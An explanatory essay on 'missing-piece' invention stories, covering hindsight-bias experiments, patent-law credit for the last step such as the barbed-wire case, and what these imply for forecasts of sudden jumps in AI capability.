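# Hindsight and the "one missing piece" story in the history of technology

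## What does it mean to say that one missing piece unlocked a technology?

Popular histories of technology often tell a missing-piece story, in which a technology was nearly complete and one late component suddenly made it work or succeed. Before somebody supplies that component, people have most of what they need to build the device, sometimes for decades, but it does not work, or works too badly for anyone to want it.

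The aeroplane is a standard example. In the usual version, experimenters around 1900 already had gliders and car makers already had petrol engines, but nobody could control a powered machine in the air. Orville and Wilbur Wright solved that problem and flew in December 1903. This is also a heroic-inventor narrative, which credits an invention to one or two exceptional people and leaves other contributors in the background. Either kind of story can occur without the other. A historian could call the light petrol engine the missing piece without making anyone a hero, or could praise an inventor for twenty years of patient work on every part of a machine. The two usually appear together because the person who supplied the missing piece is an obvious choice of hero.

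Psychologists, patent scholars and historians of technology have given reasons to distrust such stories. Their doubts matter beyond history because some people use the same stories to forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI). They make a "missing-piece forecast", which is the prediction that AI capability will jump when someone supplies one component that today's systems lack.

### Parts that need each other

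Missing-piece stories are plausible because many machines have complementary components, parts that are of little use unless the others are also present and good enough. A bicycle with a sound frame, wheels, pedals and brakes but no chain can't be pedalled anywhere. Adding the chain makes the bicycle work, but the chain on its own is about as useless as the bicycle was without it. If the back wheel had been missing instead, adding it would have made the same sudden difference. The parts also have to be good enough, because a bicycle whose chain snaps every hundred metres is still useless.

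The pattern also appears outside hardware. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of "half of a word processor", which is no use as a forerunner of a whole one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a company that designs and makes ever better products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive starts one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. An outsider would see a vast and sudden gain in ability, although most of what made it possible was already in the warehouse.

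### Three claims in one story

Someone who tells a missing-piece story usually makes three claims at once:

- **The jump claim:** performance rose suddenly when the last component arrived.
- **The credit claim:** that component, and whoever supplied it, deserves the credit for the gain.
- **The foresight claim:** people at the time could have named the component before it arrived.

Claims about a jump, about credit and about foresight need different evidence. Checking for a jump requires a series of measurements that starts well before the event. Assigning credit requires a rule for dividing up a joint result, which measurement can't supply. Showing foresight requires dated documents in which someone says what is missing before anyone has found it.

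Some of these claims can also be true when others are false. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 with the first non-stop flight. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes the jump to range, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not set the record until one could fly far enough. Meeting this late requirement produced the jump, but the speed itself came from sixteen years of earlier work on aircraft. Foresight also has degrees, since a person may be confident that something is missing and have no idea what it is. Even in hindsight, the decisive piece can be hard to identify. In some accounts of the Wright brothers' success it is control, and in others it is their wind tunnel.

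### How big is a jump?

"Suddenly" needs a measure. AI Impacts supplied one for a survey of past technologies that it undertook in order to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect by extending the past trend, and gives its size in years. The question is how long the old trend would have taken to deliver the same improvement. For a trend that grows by a steady amount each year:

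size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year, the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and a new device now reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If growth is exponential, the same calculation uses doublings. Suppose a quantity had doubled every ten years, and ten years after the last record it is eight times as high. At the old rate, that gain would have taken thirty years, so the discontinuity is twenty years.

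AI Impacts labels a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It adds the word "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks from an established trend, because an unexpected point is weaker evidence of a break when the earlier data are sparse or irregular. Researchers also use judgement earlier, when they decide what shape the old trend had, and that decision can change the size of the discontinuity. The largest such change Grace reports is for the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the same records.

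Abruptness in this sense differs from speed. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that fast progress can still be continuous if it follows a predictable pattern, and treats continuity as a measure of "surprise". AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also subtracts the years that have passed, so a century's worth of progress made in one step after a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity.

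AI Impacts does not count cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something for the first time as discontinuities. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from none to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress on the old trend but uninteresting. This exclusion matters for missing-piece stories because people tell the story of the Wright brothers as one about the first machine that worked at all. Under this rule, their flight counts as a discontinuity only if it also moved some broader measure on which people were already making progress, such as how fast a traveller could get from one city to another. AI Impacts argues that any important new ability should show up in such a measure. In 1903 aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, which was too short to affect travel between cities.

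The definition covers only the jump claim. A measured discontinuity could come from a late component, a burst of spending, or a customer who suddenly wanted something very large.

### The last gear

The best-known missing-piece argument about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 over how abruptly it would arrive. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have brains with much the same gross anatomy, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If so, AI researchers might work for years on systems of modest ability, then make a few final changes and produce a far more capable one.

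The 2008 essay hedges this more than later retellings do. The evidence "lightly suggests" a threshold, and the several million years since the two lineages split left time for many adaptations, so the human leap might be the sum of a long cascade with no final gear in it. Yudkowsky also points out that evolution cannot have had a missing gear in the literal sense. Natural selection does not build a machine around a gap and wait for the part; every intermediate animal has to survive and breed. And if the decisive change was one of motivation, say greater curiosity in an already capable brain, then Yudkowsky would not expect the same leap in AI at all. (The essay has other reasons for expecting abrupt progress, chiefly that an AI able to improve its own design could set off a feedback loop. Those do not depend on a last component.)

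Human engineers, unlike evolution, can build the rest of a machine while one part is still missing. That is one reason past inventions matter to the argument, since they may include machines that literally lacked a single part.

Several related ideas share the same vocabulary. *Missing gear for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes the missing gear, which may be a small part, from a "secret sauce", which is a major conceptual breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the breakthrough version, "some single key insight" that turns pattern-matching programs into truly intelligent ones. Rice's broadest category is the payoff threshold, a point beyond which a system becomes useful, whatever gets it there. Crossing a threshold can produce a jump without any missing piece, as in a nuclear reaction. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one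 further neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. Adding a little more of the uranium already in use can make the difference.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a recent missing-piece forecast. It suggests that weak long-term memory and the inability to keep learning may be holding AI systems back, and that something may "click" once developers fix them. It also allows that a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece, and that nobody knows how close current systems are to the threshold. The forecast includes the jump claim but very little of the foresight claim.

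### From past inventions to AI

Yudkowsky connected the gear to the history of technology in a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this one will already have changed the world a great deal. Yudkowsky answered that a forerunner with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability, let alone 95% of the effect. He gave the examples that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin both used nearly all of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wrights' earlier prototypes were not just slightly worse at flying.

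Christiano asked for "some canonical examples" of technologies that were held up until someone found a secret sauce. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers, fission weapons, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and two DeepMind programs, the Go player AlphaGo and the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2. He also listed humans and chimpanzees twice. AlphaFold 2 is an odd entry, since Yudkowsky says it succeeded because DeepMind was skilled at combining many pieces, most of which had precedents elsewhere.

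Written out in steps, the inductive argument from such cases to AI runs as follows:

1. In several important past technologies, some measure of performance rose far above its earlier trend when a last component arrived.
2. The arrival of that component explains the rise, and gradual improvement in the other parts does not.
3. These technologies are a fair sample of how technologies with complementary components develop.
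4. AI is a technology of this kind, and at least one of its components is still absent or not yet good enough.
5. People who worked on the earlier technologies could tell, before the component arrived, that it was missing and roughly what it was.
6. So, probably, AI capability will jump when someone supplies the absent component, and people who work on AI can tell roughly what it is.

A forecaster who predicts a jump without naming its cause seems not to need premise 5. But premise 4, that something in AI is missing now, is also a judgement made in advance. If experts on earlier technologies were poor at such judgements, we have reason to trust this one less.

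The argument also has a much more modest version. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky says the aim is to show that "there were earlier systems with most of the technology" does not imply "there were earlier systems with most of the impact". One sound example is enough to show this. A forecaster needs all of premises 1 to 4, and above all a fair sample, to say how likely a jump in AI is.

### Where the criticisms land

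Research on hindsight bears mainly on premise 5, that people could have named the component beforehand. Since the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s, researchers have found that people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A historian who knows that control was the Wrights' great problem will find it easy to believe that everyone should have seen it. Knowing the outcome can also change which causes seem important, so it can affect premise 2.

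Research on how credit gets assigned mainly challenges premise 2. Patent offices, prize committees and textbook writers have to attach a name and a date to an invention, and the person who completes it is a convenient choice. If they would have chosen that person no matter how much the earlier parts added, their choice is weak evidence that the final part explains the gain.

Historians of technology dispute premises 1 and 2 together. Many of them describe numerous parts improving at once while engineers kept changing their minds about what the problem was. If they are right, there may be no moment when "the last component" arrived, and so no such arrival for a jump to coincide with.

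Premise 3 concerns the choice of cases. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that anyone can draw any conclusion from history by picking the right technologies. Astral Codex Ten uses the term "reference class tennis" for the resulting exchange of analogies, in which Yudkowsky cites the atomic bomb and Christiano cites the Industrial Revolution and the steady improvement of chess programs. Even the most systematic collection has this problem. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by offering a bounty for them and searching online for steep graphs, and says its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It therefore treats its counts as a loose upper limit on how often comparable technologies make such jumps.

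## How does knowing the outcome change what seems to have mattered?

Historians described the problem before psychologists measured it. The economic historian R. H. Tawney complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied why the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the United States, wrote that warning signals look perfectly clear after a disaster but had conflicting meanings before it. If historians of technology have the same habit, they will see the part that completed a successful machine as more important, and its earlier absence as more obvious, than anyone did at the time.

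Baruch Fischhoff tested the general idea as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments with students at Israeli universities.

### A war with four endings

The best-known test used a 150-word passage about a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war began in November 1814, and the passage stops before it ends. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the country suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains and had trouble even finding the enemy in the mountains. Their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

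One group of students read only this. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which told them how the war ended, and each group got a different ending. (The British in fact won, so three of the four groups got a false one.) Everybody then estimated, in the light of the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been. These are the averages for English-speaking students, with twenty in each group:

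| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The right-hand column adds up to 171%. Fischhoff told the students that their four probabilities should add up to 100%, so the column would also add up to about 100% if every group had judged the war as it looked beforehand.

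Fischhoff repeated the test with three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases of psychotherapy) and ran two of the four events twice. In all 24 resulting comparisons, students who had read the ending thought it more probable than students who had not, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and 10.8 on average.

Odds make the change easier to compare across endings. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, or odds of about 0.51 (0.338 ÷ 0.662). Students who read that the British won gave it a 57.2% chance, or odds of about 1.34, which is 2.6 times as high. Across all 24 endings, reading an ending multiplied its odds by an average of 1.96. Unlikely endings gained the most on this measure.

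Fischhoff named the effect creeping determinism, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. "Relatively" is accurate because only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, and the rest still thought things could have gone differently.

### The fact that moved from eleventh place to first

For missing-piece stories, a less famous result from the same experiment matters more. Fischhoff had divided the passage into twelve facts, and asked the students to rate on a seven-point scale how relevant each one had been in determining the outcome. Here are the average ratings of four facts by Hebrew-speaking students, 80 of whom read the passage in five groups:

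| Fact in the passage | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The Gurkhas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| It was hard even to find the enemy in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| One British general escaped the minor defeats | 5.56 | 4.11 | 4.78 |

Students who read no ending ranked the officers' caution eleventh out of twelve, while those who read that the British won ranked it first. The second group may have imagined that the British kept losing, learned to be careful and then won. Caution had become something like a missing piece, although every group had read the same description of it. The small size of the Gurkha force ranked first among students who read no ending, but joint tenth among those who read of a British victory.

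Some of the other ratings are harder to explain. Students who believed the British had won also gave more weight to the difficulty of finding the enemy, even though it was an obstacle to winning. And they thought the one undefeated general, who looks like the natural hero of the story, was less relevant than students without an ending did. Each group had about sixteen students, so single averages are noisy, and picking out the most striking of the twelve facts after seeing the ratings also involves hindsight. The statistical test is firmer evidence. In every run of the experiment, the ending changed the ratings of some facts more than others, by more than chance would explain. It mostly shifted relevance from some facts to others, with little sign that it made the facts more relevant as a whole.

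People who change their judgment after learning the outcome may have good reason to, because the outcome is evidence. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that the Gurkhas won again, the judge can properly put the chance of a Gurkha victory above 50%, and may also have learned something about how climate affects an army.

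By the same reasoning, the Wright brothers' success is evidence that control mattered to flight. A historian explaining why they succeeded (premise 2 of the inductive argument) should use that evidence, but one asking whether experimenters in 1900 could have named control as the missing component (premise 5) has to leave it out, because those experimenters did not have it. How much hindsight weakens the foresight claim therefore depends on whether people can disregard the outcome when the question requires it.

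### Trying to ignore the ending

In the second experiment, 80 students read all four events, each with an ending, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the ending they had read were still too high in 13 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points. This was only slightly below the 10.8 points of the first experiment, in which he had not asked students to ignore the ending, and the difference could be due to chance. The Gurkha war was a partial exception, with four shifts that ranged from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 8.8 and averaged only about one point, which Fischhoff could attribute only to sampling error.

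The relevance ratings also varied with the outcome. Students trying to ignore a British victory believed that, without knowing the outcome, they would still have seen that the officers' caution was important, while those trying to ignore a Gurkha victory believed they would have seen how little it mattered.

The third experiment is closer to what historians do, because it asked people to reconstruct somebody else's view. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed an average of 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. They also expected the students elsewhere to have noticed relevant facts that they themselves had seen only in hindsight.

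People also misremember their own past opinions once they know the outcome. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. This is a reason to be careful about using inventors' memoirs and late interviews as evidence of what anybody expected.

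### Why the ending takes over

Fischhoff offered several explanations. The simplest is assimilation, in which people immediately combine the ending with what they already know about the event and reinterpret the older facts to fit. They can't subtract the ending later, because it has already changed what the other facts mean to them. People may also reason backwards from the ending. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where somebody coming from the entrance could have got lost. Historians who look for the precursors of an invention work in the same direction. Or people may anchor on the outcome, starting from a probability of 100%, looking for reasons to come down, and stopping too soon. Fischhoff thought assimilation best explained why the students underestimated the effect, since making sense of a story takes so little effort that people hardly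 notice doing it.

Later psychologists put more emphasis on causes in explaining hindsight bias. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes the causal model theory of Nestler, Blank and von Collani. According to this theory, people who learn of an event search for what led to it, find mostly causes that fit the outcome, and give those causes more weight than facts that pointed elsewhere. If they cannot find a satisfying cause, the bias should not appear, and experiments have supported this prediction. On this account, a missing piece is close to an ideal cause because it explains both the long failure and the sudden success, leaving the reader no need to look for other causes.

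Hindsight bias can occur even when the cause is uncertain. In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible conjecture about what had happened produced about as much bias as definite knowledge.

Psychologists use "hindsight bias" for three effects: a false memory of one's own forecast, an impression that the event was inevitable, and an impression that one could have foreseen it. These do not always occur together. Someone may remember a wrong election forecast perfectly and still feel that the result was bound to happen. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after they learned it, the reverse of the usual bias, while their memory of what they had expected shifted towards it. So a critic who suspects hindsight in a missing-piece story should say which effect they mean. Exaggerating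 how inevitable the outcome was makes the last component look sufficient for success, while exaggerating how foreseeable it was makes contemporaries look slow for not having named that component.

### Do the experiments replicate?

In *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the subject's first thirty years, Blank, Musch and Pohl report more than 150 articles and book chapters and two meta-analyses. Direct replications of Fischhoff's experiments are much rarer. FORRT, an open-science group, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff (1975) in its online atlas of replications, of which one succeeded and two failed.

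In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) closely repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, and reproduced the effect. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of d = 0.60, meaning the group averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, which used imagined scientific studies instead of historical events. With 608 participants, they found an effect of 0.40.

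Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowing the ending. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) registered their plan in advance, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, and also found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, they found an effect of 0.12, in the expected direction but only a fifth as large as the one Chen and colleagues found.

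A lack of statistical power does not explain the Brazilian result. If the researchers divided their participants evenly among the five groups of Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 members. A single comparison between two such groups would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time. The groups of about 178 in the successful replication would almost never miss it. An effect half as large is a different matter, since the smaller study would miss it about half the time and the larger one about one time in five. (Fischhoff's original groups, of around eighteen, would have detected even an effect of 0.60 only four times in ten. The 1975 result is persuasive because so many comparisons pointed the same way.)

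Most likely, the effect is real but varies with the people, the language and the stories, and 0.60 is too high for a general estimate. The two failures may be somewhat weaker evidence than two independent failures would be, since both added measures of depressive symptoms to the same experiment and may be related projects. All these effect sizes are for judged probability, so they don't show how large the shift in judged relevance would be in a bigger sample.

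Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also question whether knowing an outcome permanently changes people's judgments. Their 90 participants read about imagined studies. In one, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical, and the storm grew either stronger or weaker. Participants who saw a scenario with its result gave that result an average probability of 58.9%, against 49.8% from those who saw the scenario alone, an effect size of 0.36. When the first group saw the same scenario again without the result and were asked not to use it, their average dropped to 49.2%, about the same as that of people who had never seen the result, even though they had read it only minutes earlier.

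Salmen and colleagues think that people take a prominently displayed result as a hint to use it, even when told to ignore it, and that the hint disappears when the result is no longer shown. Two weeks later, 64 of the participants answered again, and their answers resembled their last ones. The average was 54.2% for those who had finished without the result in view and 63.2% for those who had finished with it. If this explanation is right, outcome knowledge does less lasting damage than Fischhoff supposed. That would be little help to readers of popular histories of invention, because the working machine is the subject of the book and stays in view throughout.

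### Hindsight in written history

A bias found by giving students a questionnaire might not appear in published histories, which rely on sources and go through editors. Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so researchers can check for the bias there by comparing versions written before an event with versions written afterwards.

Such comparisons found no trace of hindsight bias in most Wikipedia articles across a broad range of events. When researchers followed a state election, individuals developed the bias but the Wikipedia article about the election did not. Articles about disasters were the exception. Von der Beck reports that later versions of these articles selected and presented information in a way that made the event look more likely and more foreseeable.

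Readers then pick up the bias. In *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures*, 446 people in Germany, Singapore, the United States, Vietnam, Japan and Sweden read either a pre-disaster or a post-disaster version of an article about the Fukushima nuclear plant. The post-disaster version increased its readers' hindsight bias.

Von der Beck points out that an author can follow Wikipedia's rules, which require a neutral point of view and verifiable sources, and still write a biased article. An author who never considered that things might have gone otherwise may end up with sources that all support one explanation. Similarly, a history of the aeroplane could contain only true statements and still leave out the problems that experimenters in 1900 thought just as urgent as control.

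It is unknown whether histories of invention resemble the articles about disasters or the one about the election. None of these experiments, in the laboratory or on Wikipedia, asked anyone to judge an invention. One explanation for the difference between the articles is that people have an unusual need to know why disasters happen. Histories of invention are closer to the disaster articles in that they usually try to explain an outcome, but that outcome is a success and carries none of the alarm or blame. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists historical analysis and patent evaluation among the practical problems in which other disciplines have implicated the bias.

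### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff concludes in the 2025 retrospective that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, and suggests that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might do more. General training in self-assessment doesn't seem to help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been, and the training made no significant difference to this error.

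Thinking about other possible outcomes has worked better. Von der Beck cites several experiments in which it reduced the bias, apparently because it reminded people how uncertain the outcome had been. For the aeroplane, that would mean asking how powered flight might have come from someone else's design or arrived twenty years later, and which facts would then have seemed decisive.

Advice on avoiding hindsight may work better before a writer starts drafting than after. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2021), in *Debiasing Media Articles*, gave 164 people several newspaper reports about a dam and asked them to write an article from them. Some of the writers knew that the dam had collapsed. Ten coders, who did not know which writers knew this, rated how strongly each article suggested a coming disaster. Writers who received the advice before they started produced less biased articles and were less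 biased themselves. Writers who received it after finishing a draft, as a prompt to revise, did not improve.

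## Why does whoever takes the last step get the credit?

In February 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *The Barbed Wire Patent*, had to decide whether Joseph Glidden had invented anything. Fences of Glidden's design already enclosed large parts of the western plains, and the company that owned the patent was suing a competitor, Beat 'Em All, for copying the design. Beat 'Em All hardly disputed this but argued that the design contained nothing new.

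### A slightly better barb

That defence had some merit. Farmers had long used plain wire fences, but cattle pushed through them because the wire was weak or hard to see. Thorn hedges kept cattle back by hurting them, and in 1867 two inventors patented ways of putting something like thorns on wire. William Hunt threaded small spiked wheels onto it, but the wheels spun loosely and needed a clumsy flange to hold them in place. Lucien Smith used spools with four spikes each, and bent the wire slightly to stop them sliding. In 1868 Michael Kelly patented flat, diamond-shaped pieces of metal with a hole in the middle. A worker slid them onto the wire about six inches apart and fixed each one with a hammer. Hunt's and Smith's fences never came into general use. Kelly's sold, but apparently never more than 3,000 tons a year.

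In 1873 Glidden applied for a patent on a barb made from a short piece of wire coiled round one strand of the fence. A second strand, twisted round the first, clamps the barb in place without hammering. The Court thought the difference from Kelly's fence was slight, but that it had apparently made barbed wire a commercial success. The patent's owner sold 50 tons in 1874 and 44,000 tons in 1886, and its licensees sold 173,000 tons in 1887. The judges found it strange that Kelly, having come so far, had not tried a coiled wire. They remarked that "in the law of patents it is the last step that wins", and upheld the patent because Glidden had taken that step.

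Last-step credit means giving all the credit for a joint result to whoever made the final contribution. The Court's ruling was narrower than its slogan. It said Glidden could not claim the twisted wire, the barbs, or the combination of the two in Kelly's patent, and owned only the coiled barb clamped by a second strand. Calling Glidden the inventor of barbed wire therefore credits him with much more than the Court did. The distinction made little practical difference to fence makers, because the fence that farmers wanted included the part Glidden owned.

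The sales figures are also weaker evidence for the coil than they look. Fifty tons is one-sixtieth of Kelly's best year. Sales then doubled roughly every fifteen months for twelve years, which is very fast, but they did not jump when the coil arrived. Demand may have grown as people settled country with little wood for fences. The opinion also mentions, in brackets, that the company had substituted a sharp barb for a blunt one. The judges did not need to divide the growth among these causes, because they only had to decide whether the patent was valid.

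Kelly's patents contain an example of hindsight. In his 1868 patent, Kelly mentioned twisting a second wire alongside the first to strengthen the fence. In 1876, after Glidden's patent came out, Kelly obtained a reissue that claimed the second wire as a way to hold the barbs in position. The Court called this an afterthought suggested by other people's devices. A historian who read only the reissue could easily conclude that Kelly had thought of Glidden's idea in 1868.

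Beat 'Em All also called some two dozen witnesses to testify about a barbed fence that a man named Morley had shown at an Iowa county fair in 1858 and 1859. One had tied a horse to it and come back to find the animal's nose bleeding. The Court accepted that Morley had probably shown such a fence and that others had probably coiled barbs round single wires before Glidden. It admitted that one of them might have hit on Glidden's exact design. But it required proof beyond reasonable doubt, because witnesses forget and because almost every important patent attracts people who imagine they had the idea years earlier. The people who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips made a similar mistake. Glidden had published the device, put it to practical use and given it to the public, so he got the benefit of the doubt. Justice Field dissented because he saw no novelty in the invention.

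The judges were therefore deciding who could prove a claim, under rules that favoured the patent holder. A historian who relies on such a ruling to name the inventor also relies on those rules.

### One owner and one date

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A patent office can't give separate patents to two rivals for the same invention, because each could then stop the other. It can name several people who worked together as joint inventors, but people who contributed earlier and independently, as Hunt, Smith and Kelly did, get no share. Their work becomes "prior art", the existing knowledge that an examiner compares with the new claim.

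The examiner needs a date for the comparison to determine which work counts as earlier. *Nonobviousness* (Karshtedt, 2021) explains that under the current US Patent Act, this is the application's effective filing date. An inventor who does the same work but files a week later may get no patent.

A patent has to name an inventor as an administrative requirement, whereas a historian can name twelve contributors and say that the thirteenth made the device cheap enough to sell. But patents are convenient evidence because they come with a name, a date and a drawing, and a writer who relies on them can easily assume that the named inventor deserves the historical credit.

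### When a finished invention looks too easy

Novelty alone doesn't earn a patent. In 1851 the US Supreme Court began to require a degree of skill and ingenuity as well. In 1952 Congress replaced that vague requirement with a rule that the invention must not have been obvious at the time to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008) points out that Congress never said how much ingenuity is enough. Congress expected the courts to develop criteria, but they mostly haven't.

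Under this test, knowing the outcome works against the inventor. The barbed-wire judges quoted an earlier case, *Loom Company v. Higgins*, about a loom that could weave fifty yards of carpet a day, compared with forty on earlier looms. All its parts were familiar, and the challengers said that any mechanic could have put them together. The Court answered that the combination might "seem very plain to any one" now that it had succeeded, but skilled people had known those parts for years without seeing how to combine them.

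So the same last step can get too much credit from a biographer and too little from a judge.

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court listed evidence that could guard against hindsight, including a long-felt but unsolved need and the failure of others to meet it. According to Lunney and Johnson's *Not So Obvious After All* (2012), the Court then relied on hindsight itself. The case concerned a plough that broke and wore out less because Graham had rearranged the shank and the hinge plate. Nobody at the time fully understood why this worked. In court, Graham's lawyer suggested that the shank could now flex along its whole length. The judges replied that any skilled person who knew that flexing was useful would immediately have seen what to do, and they ruled the invention obvious, even though the usefulness of flexing was the insight in Graham's plough.

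A missing-piece story needs evidence from before the solution, such as other people's failed attempts. Mandel counts these failures only if the people were working on the same problem and had enough skill, time and money to have a fair chance. Only 12% of the reported obviousness cases in an eighteen-month period included any evidence of earlier failures, and not all of it would have met those conditions. Commercial success, which Mandel considers highly unreliable as evidence, came up in 33% of the cases. The same caution applies to invention stories that begin with a long wait. A component's absence for thirty years is weak evidence of how hard it was to see if few capable people were looking for it.

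The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, tried to guard against hindsight with a more mechanical test. It called a combination of known parts obvious only if something in the prior art taught, suggested or motivated the combination. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute over an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court rejected the rigid use of this test while acknowledging that hindsight distorts judgment. Holte and Sichelman (2019) showed in *Cycles of Obviousness* that courts then found substantially more patents obvious. The increase could mean either that the old test had protected trivial patents or that the new approach lets in more hindsight.

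### Baseballs, fishing lures and toothbrushes

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) measured the effect with mock jurors, using two real patents. One marked finger positions on a baseball so that pitchers could learn their grips without a personal instructor. The other added salt to the plastic of a fishing lure to make it taste salty. Participants read about a problem and the prior art, then judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Some also read what the inventor had done before judging. Lunney and Johnson, who doubted Mandel's interpretation, later ran a similar test with students on the problem of designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush.

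| Problem | Researchers | "Obvious", solution unknown | "Obvious", solution known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching pitching grips | Mandel | 24% | 76% |
| Salty fishing lure | Mandel | 23% | 59% |
| Better toothbrush | Lunney and Johnson | 48% | 70% |

Knowing the solution multiplied the odds of an "obvious" verdict by ten for the baseball, nearly five for the lure and two and a half for the toothbrush. Fischhoff's students judged the probability of historical outcomes, and knowing the outcome multiplied the odds they gave it by about two.

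Mandel found that neither jury instructions explicitly warning against hindsight nor evidence such as commercial success helped. 271 Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) extends the finding to judges and, slightly less, to patent examiners, but the tests it describes used mock jurors. Mandel's second study, *Patently Non-Obvious II*, tested the Federal Circuit's rule about combinations. The rule did not lead participants to approve trivial inventions, which its critics had feared it would, but the results did not show that it reduced hindsight either. According to 271 Blog, Mandel favours splitting the decision in two where possible, so that people judge how hard the problem was before they learn the answer.

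Lunney and Johnson object that the two groups answered different questions. People who did not know the solution judged whether any solution would be obvious, while people who knew it judged that particular solution. A sensible person could doubt that a problem has an obvious solution and still find a particular one obvious. Real jurors also hear far more than a one-page summary, including evidence about approaches that failed. In the actual baseball case, the jury knew about the marked ball and still found that nobody had proved it obvious.

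In another version of the toothbrush test, Lunney and Johnson told participants that someone had solved the problem and listed four possible solutions without saying which was real. 38% called the real one obvious, which was not significantly different from the 48% among participants who saw no solution. When participants in a further version wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same list, 58% called it obvious. Lunney and Johnson conclude that the original difference probably came from the survey's design, because two groups with the same partial hindsight gave such different answers.

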